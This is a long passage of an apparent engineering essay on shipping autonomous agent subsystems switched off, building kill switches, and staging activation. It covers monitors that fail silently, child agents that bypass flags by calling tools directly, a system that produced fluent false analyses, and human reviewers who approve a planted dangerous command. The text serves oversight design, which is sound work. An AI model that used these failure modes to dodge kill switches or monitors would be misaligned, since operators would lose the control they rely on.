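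The incident also shows a conflict between speed and caution. Cloudflare's kill switch received its instructions through a system that reaches every server within seconds. That speed helps when a rule is harming customers, but here it spread the fault across the whole network at once. This shutdown was not urgent, since the testing tool had no effect on customers. An operator with many agents can test a routine shutdown on one agent first and save the instant shutdown of all agents for emergencies.

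#### Why both companies now plan to fail open

After their outages, Google and Cloudflare promised to make some components fail open. If one of Google's quota checks breaks, Service Control should still serve requests. If a Cloudflare settings file is corrupt, the network should use a known-good version or pass traffic without scoring it.

This is compatible with the advice that agents should fail closed, because the two situations differ in what continues after the error. If a broken quota check failed closed, it would block millions of legitimate requests, whereas letting them through would only allow some excess use. A broken approval check in an agent that failed open would let through deletions and payments that nobody had authorised. Both rules can apply in the same system, with the main program continuing to run while the subsystem inside it does not act.

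### Stopping work that has already started

Turning off a scheduler only stops new work. When an operator switches off a repair subsystem, it may still have approved changes in a queue, a half-finished command and several child agents running. Unless the code handling each of these checks whether the subsystem is off, the dashboard will show "off" while the subsystem keeps making changes.

In a talk written up as *Agents Need Feature Flags* (AI Engineer, 2026), the engineer Sachin Gupta says that a shutdown must take effect in seconds, that running work must detect it at its next decision point, and that developers must build this in from the start. He also describes several ways a shutdown can fail. A program that reads the flag only when a session begins will miss a shutdown during that session. A parent agent may obey every flag while its children bypass them all by calling tools directly.

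The right response depends on the kind of work:

| Work in progress | What "off" should do |
|---|---|
| Scheduled runs | Cancel them |
| Approved changes in a queue | Hold them, and check them again before any later use |
| A call to a language model | Abandon it, or discard the reply |
| A change that is partly complete | Finish or undo it, whichever leaves a consistent state |
| Child agents | Apply the same shutdown to each of them |
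| A request already sent to an outside service | Record it, and cancel it if the service allows |

Switching off an agent is hardest when it is partway through a change. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar problem with withdrawing access to a file that someone is using. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. A repair agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database can leave it in a worse state than if the agent had stopped earlier or finished. Developers can reduce the problem by dividing long changes into short steps that each leave the system usable, and having the agent check the flag between steps.

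#### How much can happen before it stops?

The number of actions a subsystem takes after an operator presses the switch is roughly its rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to stop. In Gupta's simulated shutdown, which uses times invented for the talk, an operator presses the switch 22 seconds after the trouble begins and the running processes stop four seconds later. An agent that makes eight tool calls a minute would probably complete at most one in those four seconds. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so the same delay would have allowed roughly 6,000 more. Fast subsystems therefore need a rate limit as well as a switch.

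A flag inside the agent's own loop also works only if the loop reads it. Synthetic Heart's *agent plugin*, a small open-source agent, rereads its master setting on every call, according to its documentation. But a check at each call cannot help if a process has stalled, or if a child agent runs code that omits the check.

Separating proposal from authority makes a reliable shutdown easier. If every change passes through one executor, the operator can stop all changes there, either by having the executor check the master flag before each one or by revoking the credentials it uses for that subsystem. The planner and its child agents may keep drafting for a few minutes, which costs money but changes nothing. If the agents hold their own credentials, the operator has to find and stop each agent.

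Gupta also recommends alerting the responsible people every time somebody uses a kill switch. Otherwise a team can spend hours investigating why its agent has stopped.

### Flags multiply the states to test

Default-off protects operators one feature at a time, but every flag doubles the number of configurations in which the software can run. With *n* independent on-off flags, there are 2ⁿ:

| Flags | Configurations |
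|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Developers usually test the configuration they ship and the one they use themselves. An operator who enables two features may be the first person to run them together. For example, a log-cleaning subsystem and a failure-analysis subsystem might each work correctly alone, but with both enabled, the first might delete logs that the second needs.

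AI Engineer reports that Gupta advises testing every combination of flag-driven prompts that the system can select. That is realistic for five flags but not for 20. Testing every pair of flags takes fewer runs. Twenty flags form 190 pairs, each with four on-off combinations, for a total of 760 cases. Each test run covers 190 of these cases, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all, though they may miss faults that need three particular flags.

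Developers can also design flags that combine in fewer ways. A master flag with *n* permissions below it produces 2ⁿ + 1 distinct behaviours instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹, because the permissions make no difference while the master flag is off. An ordered setting reduces the number further. Gupta describes three levels of autonomy, in which the agent recommends an action, prepares it for a person to confirm, or carries it out. One setting with three values can represent these levels, whereas two separate flags would allow four combinations, including one in which the agent may act without confirmation but may not prepare an action.

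### Flags that nobody removes

Developers should remove a release flag once its feature is on everywhere, but the work is dull and they often postpone it. Chandratre and Datar (2026) report in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that DoorDash, the delivery company where they work, has more than 56,000 flags in about 623 code repositories and creates about 2,300 more each month. In May 2026, 1,659 of its flags were stale.

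That is only about 3% of the total, but DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove each one, so clearing them by hand would take between 1,659 and 3,318 hours. If all 2,300 flags created in a month eventually needed the same treatment, the work would occupy 14 to 29 full-time engineers. (This assumes 160 hours a month each, and overstates the need, because some flags are permanent.)

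DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it is not on a list of exceptions. An autonomous subsystem's master flag, which is off by default, can easily meet all four conditions while doing what its operator wants. Datadog tells customers to mark kill switches as permanent so that the service never reports them as stale, and developers should do the same for master flags.

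Removing such a flag by mistake can be worse than leaving it. Chandratre and Datar point out that the default in the code may differ from the value in use, so a cleanup tool that reads only the code may preserve the wrong behaviour. Their system looks up the live value, and an engineer confirms it. A developer whose customers run the software on their own machines usually cannot look up those values. If that developer decides a feature is mature and deletes its flag, the next update turns the feature on for every operator who had chosen to keep it off.

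DoorDash's cleanup system uses language-model agents that propose code changes for engineers to review. Of 50 recent removals, engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after minor revision. They had to finish the other five themselves because the agents had removed most of the old code but missed one or two connections across several files. Chandratre and Datar warn about this kind of leftover code in their introduction, citing the Knight losses. On average, each removal cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes. Chandratre and Datar saw no new faults in the 50 changes, but the sample covers only recent flags in one programming language at one company.

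### The case for shipping it on

The strongest practical argument against default-off is that operators may never get most of the benefit. An operator who does not know about a repair subsystem will keep repairing faults by hand. In the calculation above, an installation with a possible loss of $50,000 gives up an expected $100 a month, net of risk, while the subsystem stays off. If 1,000 such installations never change the default, they give up an expected $1.2 million a year without anyone reporting an incident. Developers can reduce this loss by telling operators about the feature during setup and asking them to choose, but some operators will still refuse anything they do not have time to read about.

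Disabled code also goes untested in real use. Google's new checks sat unused for two weeks before they first ran and crashed. Power Peg was off for nine years, and for the last seven it had a fault that Knight would have found if it had still been using the function. A feature that is on for everyone gets reports from thousands of users, while one that is off gets them only from the few who enable it, who may be more skilled than the rest. This is a good reason for developers to run a default-off subsystem continuously in their own installations, but it doesn't justify making unprepared customers the testers.

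Swink AgentShore's *YOLO by design* raises a different objection, that a learned manager "can't learn" if it asks a person before every move, because it ends up modelling the person's patience more than the state of the project. In AgentShore, a trained manager runs a coding project by assigning work to agents, and it learns by reinforcement, a method that rewards choices with good results. By default, it creates and closes GitHub issues, opens requests to merge code, and merges those that have an approval and pass their tests, all without asking a person.

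Requiring a person's approval can make the manager harder to evaluate. If the person refuses a third of its proposals, the manager gets no data on how those would have turned out. If the person takes a day to answer, it is hard to tell whether a delay came from a poor choice or the slow reply. The page gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The argument also concerns approving each action, which a master flag does not require. An operator can switch AgentShore on once and let it learn without interruption. Someone who installs a product to manage a project has arguably already decided to switch it on. The situation is different when an update adds an autonomous manager to a tool that people installed for another purpose.

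Swink AgentShore limits the argument for learning from experience to mistakes that a project can survive. Its executor blocks merges that lack approval or have failing tests, spending over budget, and GitHub changes without an audit record. The author of a change may never review it, even if a person asks for an exception. The stated reason is that irreversible mistakes are too harmful to learn about by making them. By the developers' reasoning, a new subsystem that can do irreversible damage should not start by learning from experience.

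### When "off" removes protection

A safety monitor is the hardest case for default-off. Suppose a subsystem checks an agent's network traffic for signs of an intruder and can cut the agent's connection. If it ships switched off, it will not monitor installations that nobody has reviewed.

The cost formula still works if *B* includes the losses that the monitor prevents. For example, if a successful intrusion would cost $250,000 and the monitor reduces the monthly chance of one from 1% to 0.4%, it saves an expected $1,500 a month. If the monitor also has a 0.2% chance each month of cutting a vital connection by mistake, which would also cost $250,000, the expected loss is $500 a month. With these invented figures, shipping the monitor off would cost the average installation $1,000 a month.

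It is usually better to separate the monitor's two jobs. Watching and raising alarms changes nothing, so that part can ship switched on. Cutting connections can do serious harm. If alarms alone provide $1,000 of the $1,500 benefit, automatic disconnection adds $500 and costs $500, so the developer can leave that choice to the operator. The anomaly consumer that knuckles-team ships switched on is a similar case.

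A monitor also needs different rules for errors. If its settings are missing or malformed, it should keep running with built-in values and report the fault. Otherwise, an attacker could disable it by corrupting one file.

It should not sit under the master flag of the agent it watches. If it does, an operator who switches off a misbehaving agent also stops the monitor, while queued changes and child agents may still be active. The operator should be able to stop the agent first and the monitor later. Developers can go further and make the agent depend on the monitor:

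`agent may act = master flag on AND monitor running`

With this rule, a missing monitor leads to a refusal, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires, so the agent cannot run unwatched. But every fault in the monitor also stops the agent. That is acceptable for an agent that tidies code but dangerous for one that keeps a hospital's systems running, whose operator may prefer to let a few essential actions continue.

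"Off" can also become unsafe over time. A subsystem that renews security certificates can safely start off if a person still renews them. After a year of automatic renewals, nobody may remember how, and if the subsystem is then switched off, the website will fail when the next certificate expires. A default-off flag should therefore apply only to new installations and new features. Developers should treat an update that resets an established subsystem to "off" as carefully as switching a new one on, because other parts of the system now depend on it.

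## What should an operator know before switching it on?

Before turning on a subsystem that ships switched off, an operator needs evidence of what it will try to do, what effects its actions will have, how often it goes wrong, and whether the switch works. No single trial covers all of this, so operators usually give a new subsystem more freedom in stages.

An operator can set how much an agent does on its own without changing its abilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for people who design agents, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. For example, a designer may require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task.

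### Six steps from off to automatic

| Step | What the operator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Off | How often faults occur and how well people handle them | How the subsystem behaves |
| Dry run on stored inputs | Whether it handles known cases | Whether it handles new ones |
| Shadow mode on live inputs | What it would do, how often and at what running cost | What its actions would cause |
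| Proposals only | Whether people find its proposals sound | Whether the proposals work, unless somebody applies them |
| Approval of each action | What approved actions cause, and whether the operator can reverse them | What rejected actions would have caused, and how it performs without review |
| Automatic action within limits | How it performs at full speed | Rare failures, and the effect of later changes |

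The period when a subsystem is off provides a baseline. If engineers already fix most faults within ten minutes, a repair subsystem that takes eight offers little improvement, but the operator will only know this if someone recorded how long the engineers' repairs took.

A dry run is safe and quick, and a subsystem can work through a year of stored faults in an afternoon. But the subsystem's developers may have designed it around those same faults. Stored inputs also don't change in response to what the subsystem does. If it tries to read a log file that nobody saved, the run can't show what it would have done next.

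Shadow mode removes both problems by using live inputs, but it can't show the effects of the subsystem's actions because it never carries them out. Say a service hangs at 10:00, and a subsystem that checks every five minutes decides to restart it. In shadow mode nothing restarts, so the service is still hanging at 10:05 and the subsystem makes the same decision again. By 11:00 the log contains 12 intended restarts, where a live subsystem might have needed one. The log also can't show that a restart would cut off customers halfway through an order, or that engineers would watch the service less closely once they knew that software was managing it.

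At the "proposals only" step, people read the output and may carry it out by hand. Their agreement is useful as an opinion of the proposal if they have time to read it properly. The operator sees consequences only once the executor applies approved actions, and only for those actions. Reviewers tend to approve what they understand, so the record may contain few difficult cases.

An operator can give a subsystem different levels of authority for different actions. For example, the operator might let it restart a service automatically but only propose code changes, and can adjust either limit later.

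### A monitor that passed its trial

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes one move from shadow mode to live operation in unusual detail. Wu runs a system of language-model agents that writes digests and analyses. The system sometimes turned an internal error into fluent but false text, for example by writing an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. Wu built a monitor to catch such output.

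The monitor checks each text against five fixed rules drawn from past incidents. If a rule fires, a language model reads the text and gives a verdict, which must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation it cannot find in the text. In shadow mode, verdicts appear only in a labelled part of a daily report. When the monitor is on, they also lower the system's quality scores and alert a person.

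On stored cases, the fixed rules flagged all six known faults and none of four sound texts, but they missed all four faults of kinds they had not been designed for. When Wu disabled the relevant rule for each known fault, the monitor missed that fault, which shows that every rule has an effect. These results give no reason to expect the monitor to catch new faults, and 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled left no sign in the text that any such monitor could detect.

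#### Criteria fixed in advance

People who build a monitor usually want to see it running, though some keep a useful one in shadow mode for too long because they fear false alarms. To guard against both, Wu set three criteria for activation before reading the shadow data:

- no pattern of false alarms remained unrepaired;
- the monitor had made at least one confirmed catch, or had gone through the whole window without a verdict;
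- clean days cost almost nothing in calls to a language model.

The first live run, before the official window, produced a false alarm. A rule flagged star ratings shared by about ten sources as repeated filler text, and Wu corrected it the same day. The shadow window then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, without a verdict. Wu checked the criteria on 24 July, found all three met, and switched on the monitor the next day.

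Wu planned to study 14 days of enforcement but observed 12. The rules excluded one day because its record lacked a required field, and the computer was off for another. The monitor gave no verdicts in those 12 days, so its live precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, is undefined. As promised beforehand, Wu reports the quiet period as an absence of evidence.

The promise was slightly less strict than Wu's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the analysis rules were fixed before enforcement began, but the paper gives the date as 31 July, five days after the first day of enforcement. Nobody had analysed the data by then, though any verdict would already have alerted the operator.

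A larger weakness is that a monitor connected to nothing would have met all three criteria. It would have raised no false alarms, completed a window without verdicts and cost nothing. Wu knowingly accepted a clean window, reasoning that promoting a silent monitor adds no noise. That is reasonable for a monitor if nobody relies on it yet. An operator about to let a subsystem change things should also require evidence that it has done something right.

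The monitor could stay silent even when there was something to find. On 18 August, the operator noticed two false credibility labels in a routine report that the monitor had passed, and Wu added a sixth rule that day. By 5 October, the monitor had completed another 56 daily records without a verdict.

### The switch was not connected

During the study, the monitor itself failed silently in ten ways:

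| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It looked for its list of jobs in the wrong place, and for five days scanned three disabled jobs and logged success | Its own report mentioned an outdated warning, and a person traced the cause |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound report and declared the report cut short | A person checked the report |
| Preview runs saved their scores in the live record | Code audit |
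| Its automated tests added invented failures to the live record for about two months | Data check before activation |
| Its launcher never loaded the file that contained the mode setting | Check of the switch before activation |
| Once it was on, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the scores | Code audit on the first day |
| A model's 90% confidence that a text was sound could appear as 90% confidence that it was faulty | Code audit |
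| If the program failed to save the daily report, it still recorded success | Code audit |
| It twice reported a current fault in a duplicate filter, once using dates from before the filter existed and once after a real fault had been repaired | A person questioned the monitor's report |
| Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it would have recorded a day of total failure as free of serious faults | Code audit |

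The launcher fault matters most for anyone about to use a master flag. Wu intended to activate the monitor by changing a setting in a file, but the launcher did not read that file. The monitor was in shadow mode only because that was the code's default. If Wu had changed the setting without checking that it reached the program, the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode, and Wu would have analysed the following weeks as if the monitor were active.

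After Wu repaired the launcher, the setting reached the program but still had no effect, because the program added the verdicts to a list after it had used that list to prepare the scoring. The daily report labeled the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the scores were identical to those in shadow mode.

A switch that defaults to off but isn't connected to anything is safe but misleading, because it looks like a working one until somebody needs it. Since reading the setting back is not an adequate test, an operator should plant a known fault, trace it to its final effect with the switch on, then turn the switch off and confirm that the effect stops.

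The evidence used to decide on activation also needs checking. For two months, Wu's test suite added about three false failures a day to the history that would be used for that decision. The preview runs did similar damage, so even a "dry run" needs a check that it leaves nothing behind. Audits after the study found more checks that reported success when they were broken. One reported that an audit log was intact when the whole log was gone, and a scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" when it could not run. An operator can find such faults by making a test copy and deliberately breaking whatever each check is supposed to measure.

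The monitor's ordinary operation revealed none of the ten failures, apart from the clue to the first in its report. A draft of the paper listed only eight, and Wu found the other two by comparing it with the project's change log.

Wu's study covers one system with one operator. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build the monitor, evaluate it and draft the paper. Repairs after the earlier incidents may also have left fewer faults for the monitor to catch. Above all, the monitor only reads and reports, so the study contains no evidence about the consequences of autonomous actions. The study is useful as a tested procedure and a list of things to check, but not as an estimate of how often such faults occur elsewhere.

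### How little a clean record proves

A subsystem that has made no mistakes so far may still have a true failure rate above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to bound that rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces the rule to medical statistics in the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

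The derivation, as Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives it, starts from the chance of a clean record. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
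```

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean proposals, a failure rate as high as about 1% is still compatible with the evidence. At that rate, a subsystem that makes 50 proposals a day would make a bad one every two days on average. If one of the 300 had been bad, the bound would be about 1.6%. The same arithmetic gives the 1,500 installation-months that a developer would need to show that the monthly chance of serious harm is below 0.2%.

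Wu's 26 quiet days are consistent with false alarms on up to 11% of days, and the 12 days of enforcement alone are consistent with up to 22%. These figures come from the exact formula because the approximation is poor below about 30 trials. Neither figure limits how many faults the monitor might miss, since a day without faults does not test whether the monitor can find one.

The bound is deliberately cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the caution, which can distort a comparison between options. An operator should use the bound to decide whether a record is long enough, and a more central estimate to compare costs and benefits.

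#### When even 3/*n* is too optimistic

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists the rule's conditions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. An agent's record can easily violate the conditions of independence and constant probability.

Trials are dependent when they share a cause. If 300 clean proposals came from 15 faults, with 20 near-identical proposals for each, the record may amount to only 15 trials, which would give a bound of 18%. Counting separate faults is safer than counting proposals.

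The probability also changes with the inputs. If only 10 of the 300 proposals concerned databases, the bound for database work is 26%, however good the other 290 were. Similarly, results from a quiet month are weak evidence of how the subsystem will perform in a busy one.

A new model version may behave differently on every kind of input, so the count starts again from zero. A changed prompt, tool or rule can also reset the count. Wu's monitor gained its sixth rule during the 56 later records, so those records can't simply be added to the earlier ones. The old record is still a reason to expect the new version to be roughly as good, but the formula doesn't measure how strong that reason is.

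A record can also look clean because reviewers missed the failures. If they notice only half of the bad proposals, the bound doubles, so 300 apparently clean proposals are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

### What Azure learned by applying its own advice

The automatic tuning feature in Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's hosted database service, went through several of these steps at a very large scale. Among other things, the feature recommends indexes, which are sorted structures that let a database find rows without reading a whole table. An index speeds up some queries, but it takes up space and slows down changes to the data.

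*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reported that the service generated recommendations for every database, applied them automatically for "a large fraction" of them, and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explains that the service makes recommendations even when the customer hasn't allowed automatic changes, so a customer can read them before deciding whether to allow those changes.

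When the service applies an index itself, it compares query performance before and after. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the comparison takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. If the queries get slower or don't improve significantly, the service removes the index. An earlier release cut the time needed to reverse a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less.

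The service has often needed this ability. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) reports, citing the 2019 paper, that the service had to reverse around 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries slower. The recommendations rest on the database's own estimates of how long a query will take, which can be wrong. Some errors appeared only once the index existed, so reading the proposals more carefully would not have revealed them.

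The team's experiments show why an operator should not rely on an average from somebody else's queries. When they tuned 724 queries one at a time, total running time fell by 47%, but 46 of the queries became significantly slower. Total time rose in three of the 14 query sets, by up to 17%.

#### Approval can bypass the safety check

When a customer accepts a recommendation in Azure's control panel, the change gets the same validation and reversal as with automatic tuning, but it gets neither if the customer copies the recommended command and runs it by hand. A cautious operator who insists on running each change by hand may therefore have less protection than one who lets the service do it. In an agent system, approved proposals should go through the same executor as automatic ones, with the same checks afterwards.

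Brent Ozar's *Performance Tuning* (2019) describes a hands-on test of the service in which the control panel showed an index as "Executing" for hours before the index existed. The index appeared about half an hour after Ozar stopped an artificial load on the database, and he guessed that the service had been waiting for a quiet period. The script that creates the index first rereads the setting and stops if it is off or missing, so a customer could still prevent the index by turning the setting off during the wait. They cannot count on this after the build starts, because Microsoft's documentation warns that the service will not pause or cancel an index it has begun to build, even if the database unexpectedly becomes busy.

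#### The default moved both ways

Automatic tuning became available in early 2016 and was off by default, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *AI-Based Automatic Tuning Is New Default for Azure SQL Database* (2017). In January 2018, Microsoft began turning it on for customers who had not chosen a setting, with two weeks' notice by email. It cited two years of use and automatic reversal as its reasons.

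Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that automatic index creation and removal would now be off by default, while a feature that returns a slow query to its last good execution plan would stay on. The notice gives no specific reason, so it is not evidence that automatic indexing had failed. Those are still the defaults in Azure SQL Database. Microsoft Fabric, a newer data platform, creates indexes automatically unless the customer opts out.

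Index tuning is an unusually good candidate for automation. Removing a new index restores the previous setup without touching the data, and the service can measure query speed within days. Few agent actions have both advantages. Nobody can unsend an email, and a poor code change may not cause problems for months. An operator has reason to keep approving such actions individually for longer.

### A worked activation record

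An activation record is a short document that states what the operator is switching on and why. The example below is for a repair subsystem that adjusts the memory limits of three reporting services after they crash. It is about to move from approval of each change to automatic changes. (All the details are invented.)

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Memory limits of three named services, between 1 and 4 gigabytes, at most two changes a day for each. All other repairs remain proposals. |
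| Version | The model, prompt and tools in use on 1 June 2026. Any change to them restores approval of each action. |
| Thresholds, fixed on 1 May | At least 100 separate faults without a harmful change, all planted faults handled, and reversal within 10 minutes |
| Evidence | 20 of 20 stored faults handled, 8 of them unknown to the developers; 30 days in shadow mode; 300 approved changes for 100 separate faults, none harmful; 5 of 5 planted faults handled |
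| Owner | One named engineer, with a named deputy |
| Activation and expiry | 12 October 2026 to 12 January 2027, then back to approval of each action |
| Switch test | With the flag on, a planted fault led to a change. With it off, the same fault led to none. |
| Reversal test | On a test copy, an engineer applied a limit that was too low, and the executor restored the old one in 6 minutes |
| Conditions for switching off | Two harmful changes within 30 days, one failed reversal, gaps in the log, or no owner available |

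The record names the services, which keeps the scope narrow enough for the evidence to cover it. If the scope were "memory problems" instead, the subsystem could act on a payment database even though the evidence came from its work with reports.

The evidence includes 300 changes, but the operator counts the 100 faults, because several changes to one service after one crash are not independent. The upper bound on harmful outcomes is therefore about 3% per fault, or up to nine harmful changes a year at 25 faults a month. Each would slow some reports for about ten minutes, which this operator can tolerate. The same record would not justify automatic changes to a system where ten minutes of trouble is very expensive.

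The executor has to enforce the expiry date, since a date that exists only in a document depends on someone remembering it. On that date the subsystem goes back to asking for approval instead of stopping, because the engineers may depend on it by January. If the version has not changed and another 75 faults have passed without harm, the owner can renew the record with a bound of about 1.7%.

A threshold for switching off should catch a real decline without being triggered by every piece of bad luck. With a threshold of two harmful changes in a month of 25 faults, a subsystem whose true rate of harm is 1% per fault has about a 3% chance of being switched off that month. If the rate is 10%, the chance is 73%. A threshold of one would catch the decline sooner, in 93% of such months, but it would also switch off a subsystem with a 1% rate in about 22% of months. For this subsystem a false stop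 only returns some work to the engineers, so a stricter operator could reasonably choose the lower threshold. A single failed reversal, however, is enough to switch the subsystem off, because the operator accepted the 3% bound on the assumption that the executor can undo a bad change.

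## Does human review still work when proposals are many?

The approved changes in an activation record are good evidence only if somebody read them properly. The combined rule has the same weakness, because a required approval protects the operator only while the approver has time to judge. Software can draft proposals much faster than people can read them, so an operator should first compare the work with the time available:

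`workload = proposals per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes available`

Suppose a repair subsystem makes 120 proposals a day and each takes five minutes to review. That is ten hours of work. A single reviewer with six hours has a workload of 1.67 and must either let a queue grow or spend only three minutes on each proposal. The table compares both choices with hiring a second reviewer. It assumes that 5% of proposals are harmful and that a reviewer catches 80% of those in five minutes but only 50% in three. (These rates are invented.)

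| Response | Decisions a day | Added to the queue each day | Harmful proposals approved each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to five minutes | 72 | 48 | 0.7 |
| Cut to three minutes | 120 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Add a second reviewer | 120 | 0 | 1.2 |

With the first choice, 240 proposals are waiting after five days, which is more than three days' work. By the time the reviewer reaches a repair, the fault may have changed or an engineer may have fixed it by hand. The problem with the second choice is harder to notice because there is no queue and every proposal has an approval. However, more than twice as many harmful changes get through as with two reviewers.

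Delays also build up before the workload reaches 1, because proposals arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is the review time divided by (1 − workload). If a review takes five minutes, that average is 10 minutes at a workload of 0.5 and 100 minutes at 0.95. The operator can keep the wait short by capping the subsystem at, say, 60 proposals a day, which gives a workload of 0.83 and an average of 30 minutes, but some faults will then remain until a person finds them.

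### One company whose proposals tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main version. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

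The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the changes were longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mostly by adding automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
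| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that went through without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and the total number of changes also grew substantially. If both figures have the same baseline, about nine times as many changes went through without a human reviewer. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if people have a fixed amount of careful attention to give, although a reviewer can also read a change closely and approve it without commenting.

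Lighter review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less, but He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The developers also started this work themselves, so they knew more about each change than an operator knows about a repair that a subsystem drafts overnight.

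### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must answer many permission requests. Much of the data on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

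A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97. To find out whether users are reading the requests, somebody has to plant one they should refuse.

Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

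The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but even at the start about five in six testers approved the command, so asking less often would solve only part of the problem. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, an operator who relies on a person to catch most dangerous commands would need evidence that their own reviewers do much better.

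Many people stop answering permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

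Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that users stop dangerous actions in time. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), then because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Watching also does not help when an action takes a second and cannot be undone. Such actions appeared to make up only 0.8% of those Anthropic sampled from its wider customer base, but that is about 8,000 of almost a million.

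*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including actual damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not give enough information for a sensible decision. Six reports involved both. People rarely report approvals that worked, so the study explains how review fails but does not show how often.

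Software that learns from past approvals can mistake fatigue for trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who approves 40 file deletions may be happy for the agent to delete files, or may have stopped reading after the tenth. If the agent then offers to stop asking, a person who has stopped reading gives up that check without meaning to. Salerno and colleagues also recommend separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach, because a bare "no" could mean either.

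### Six ways to reduce the load

Each of these remedies asks less of the reviewer, but only some of them leave the decision with a person:

| Remedy | Who decides on routine actions | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A person, by setting fixed limits | Damage inside the limits |
| Rules written by users | The user, in advance | Rules that are too broad, and bad approvals where the rule is "ask" |
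| Automated reviewer | A model | Harmful actions that the model misses |
| Selection by risk | Whoever ranks the proposals, which may be a model | Harmful proposals with a low ranking |
| Batch review | A person, after the work | Bad changes overlooked in a large batch |
| Clearer requests | A person, one action at a time | Approval of actions that only sound reasonable |

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary because the agent can act freely inside it. It does this without giving any model authority, and its limits don't weaken as people tire. Jing's results also suggest that a sandbox can stop attacks that get past a gate.

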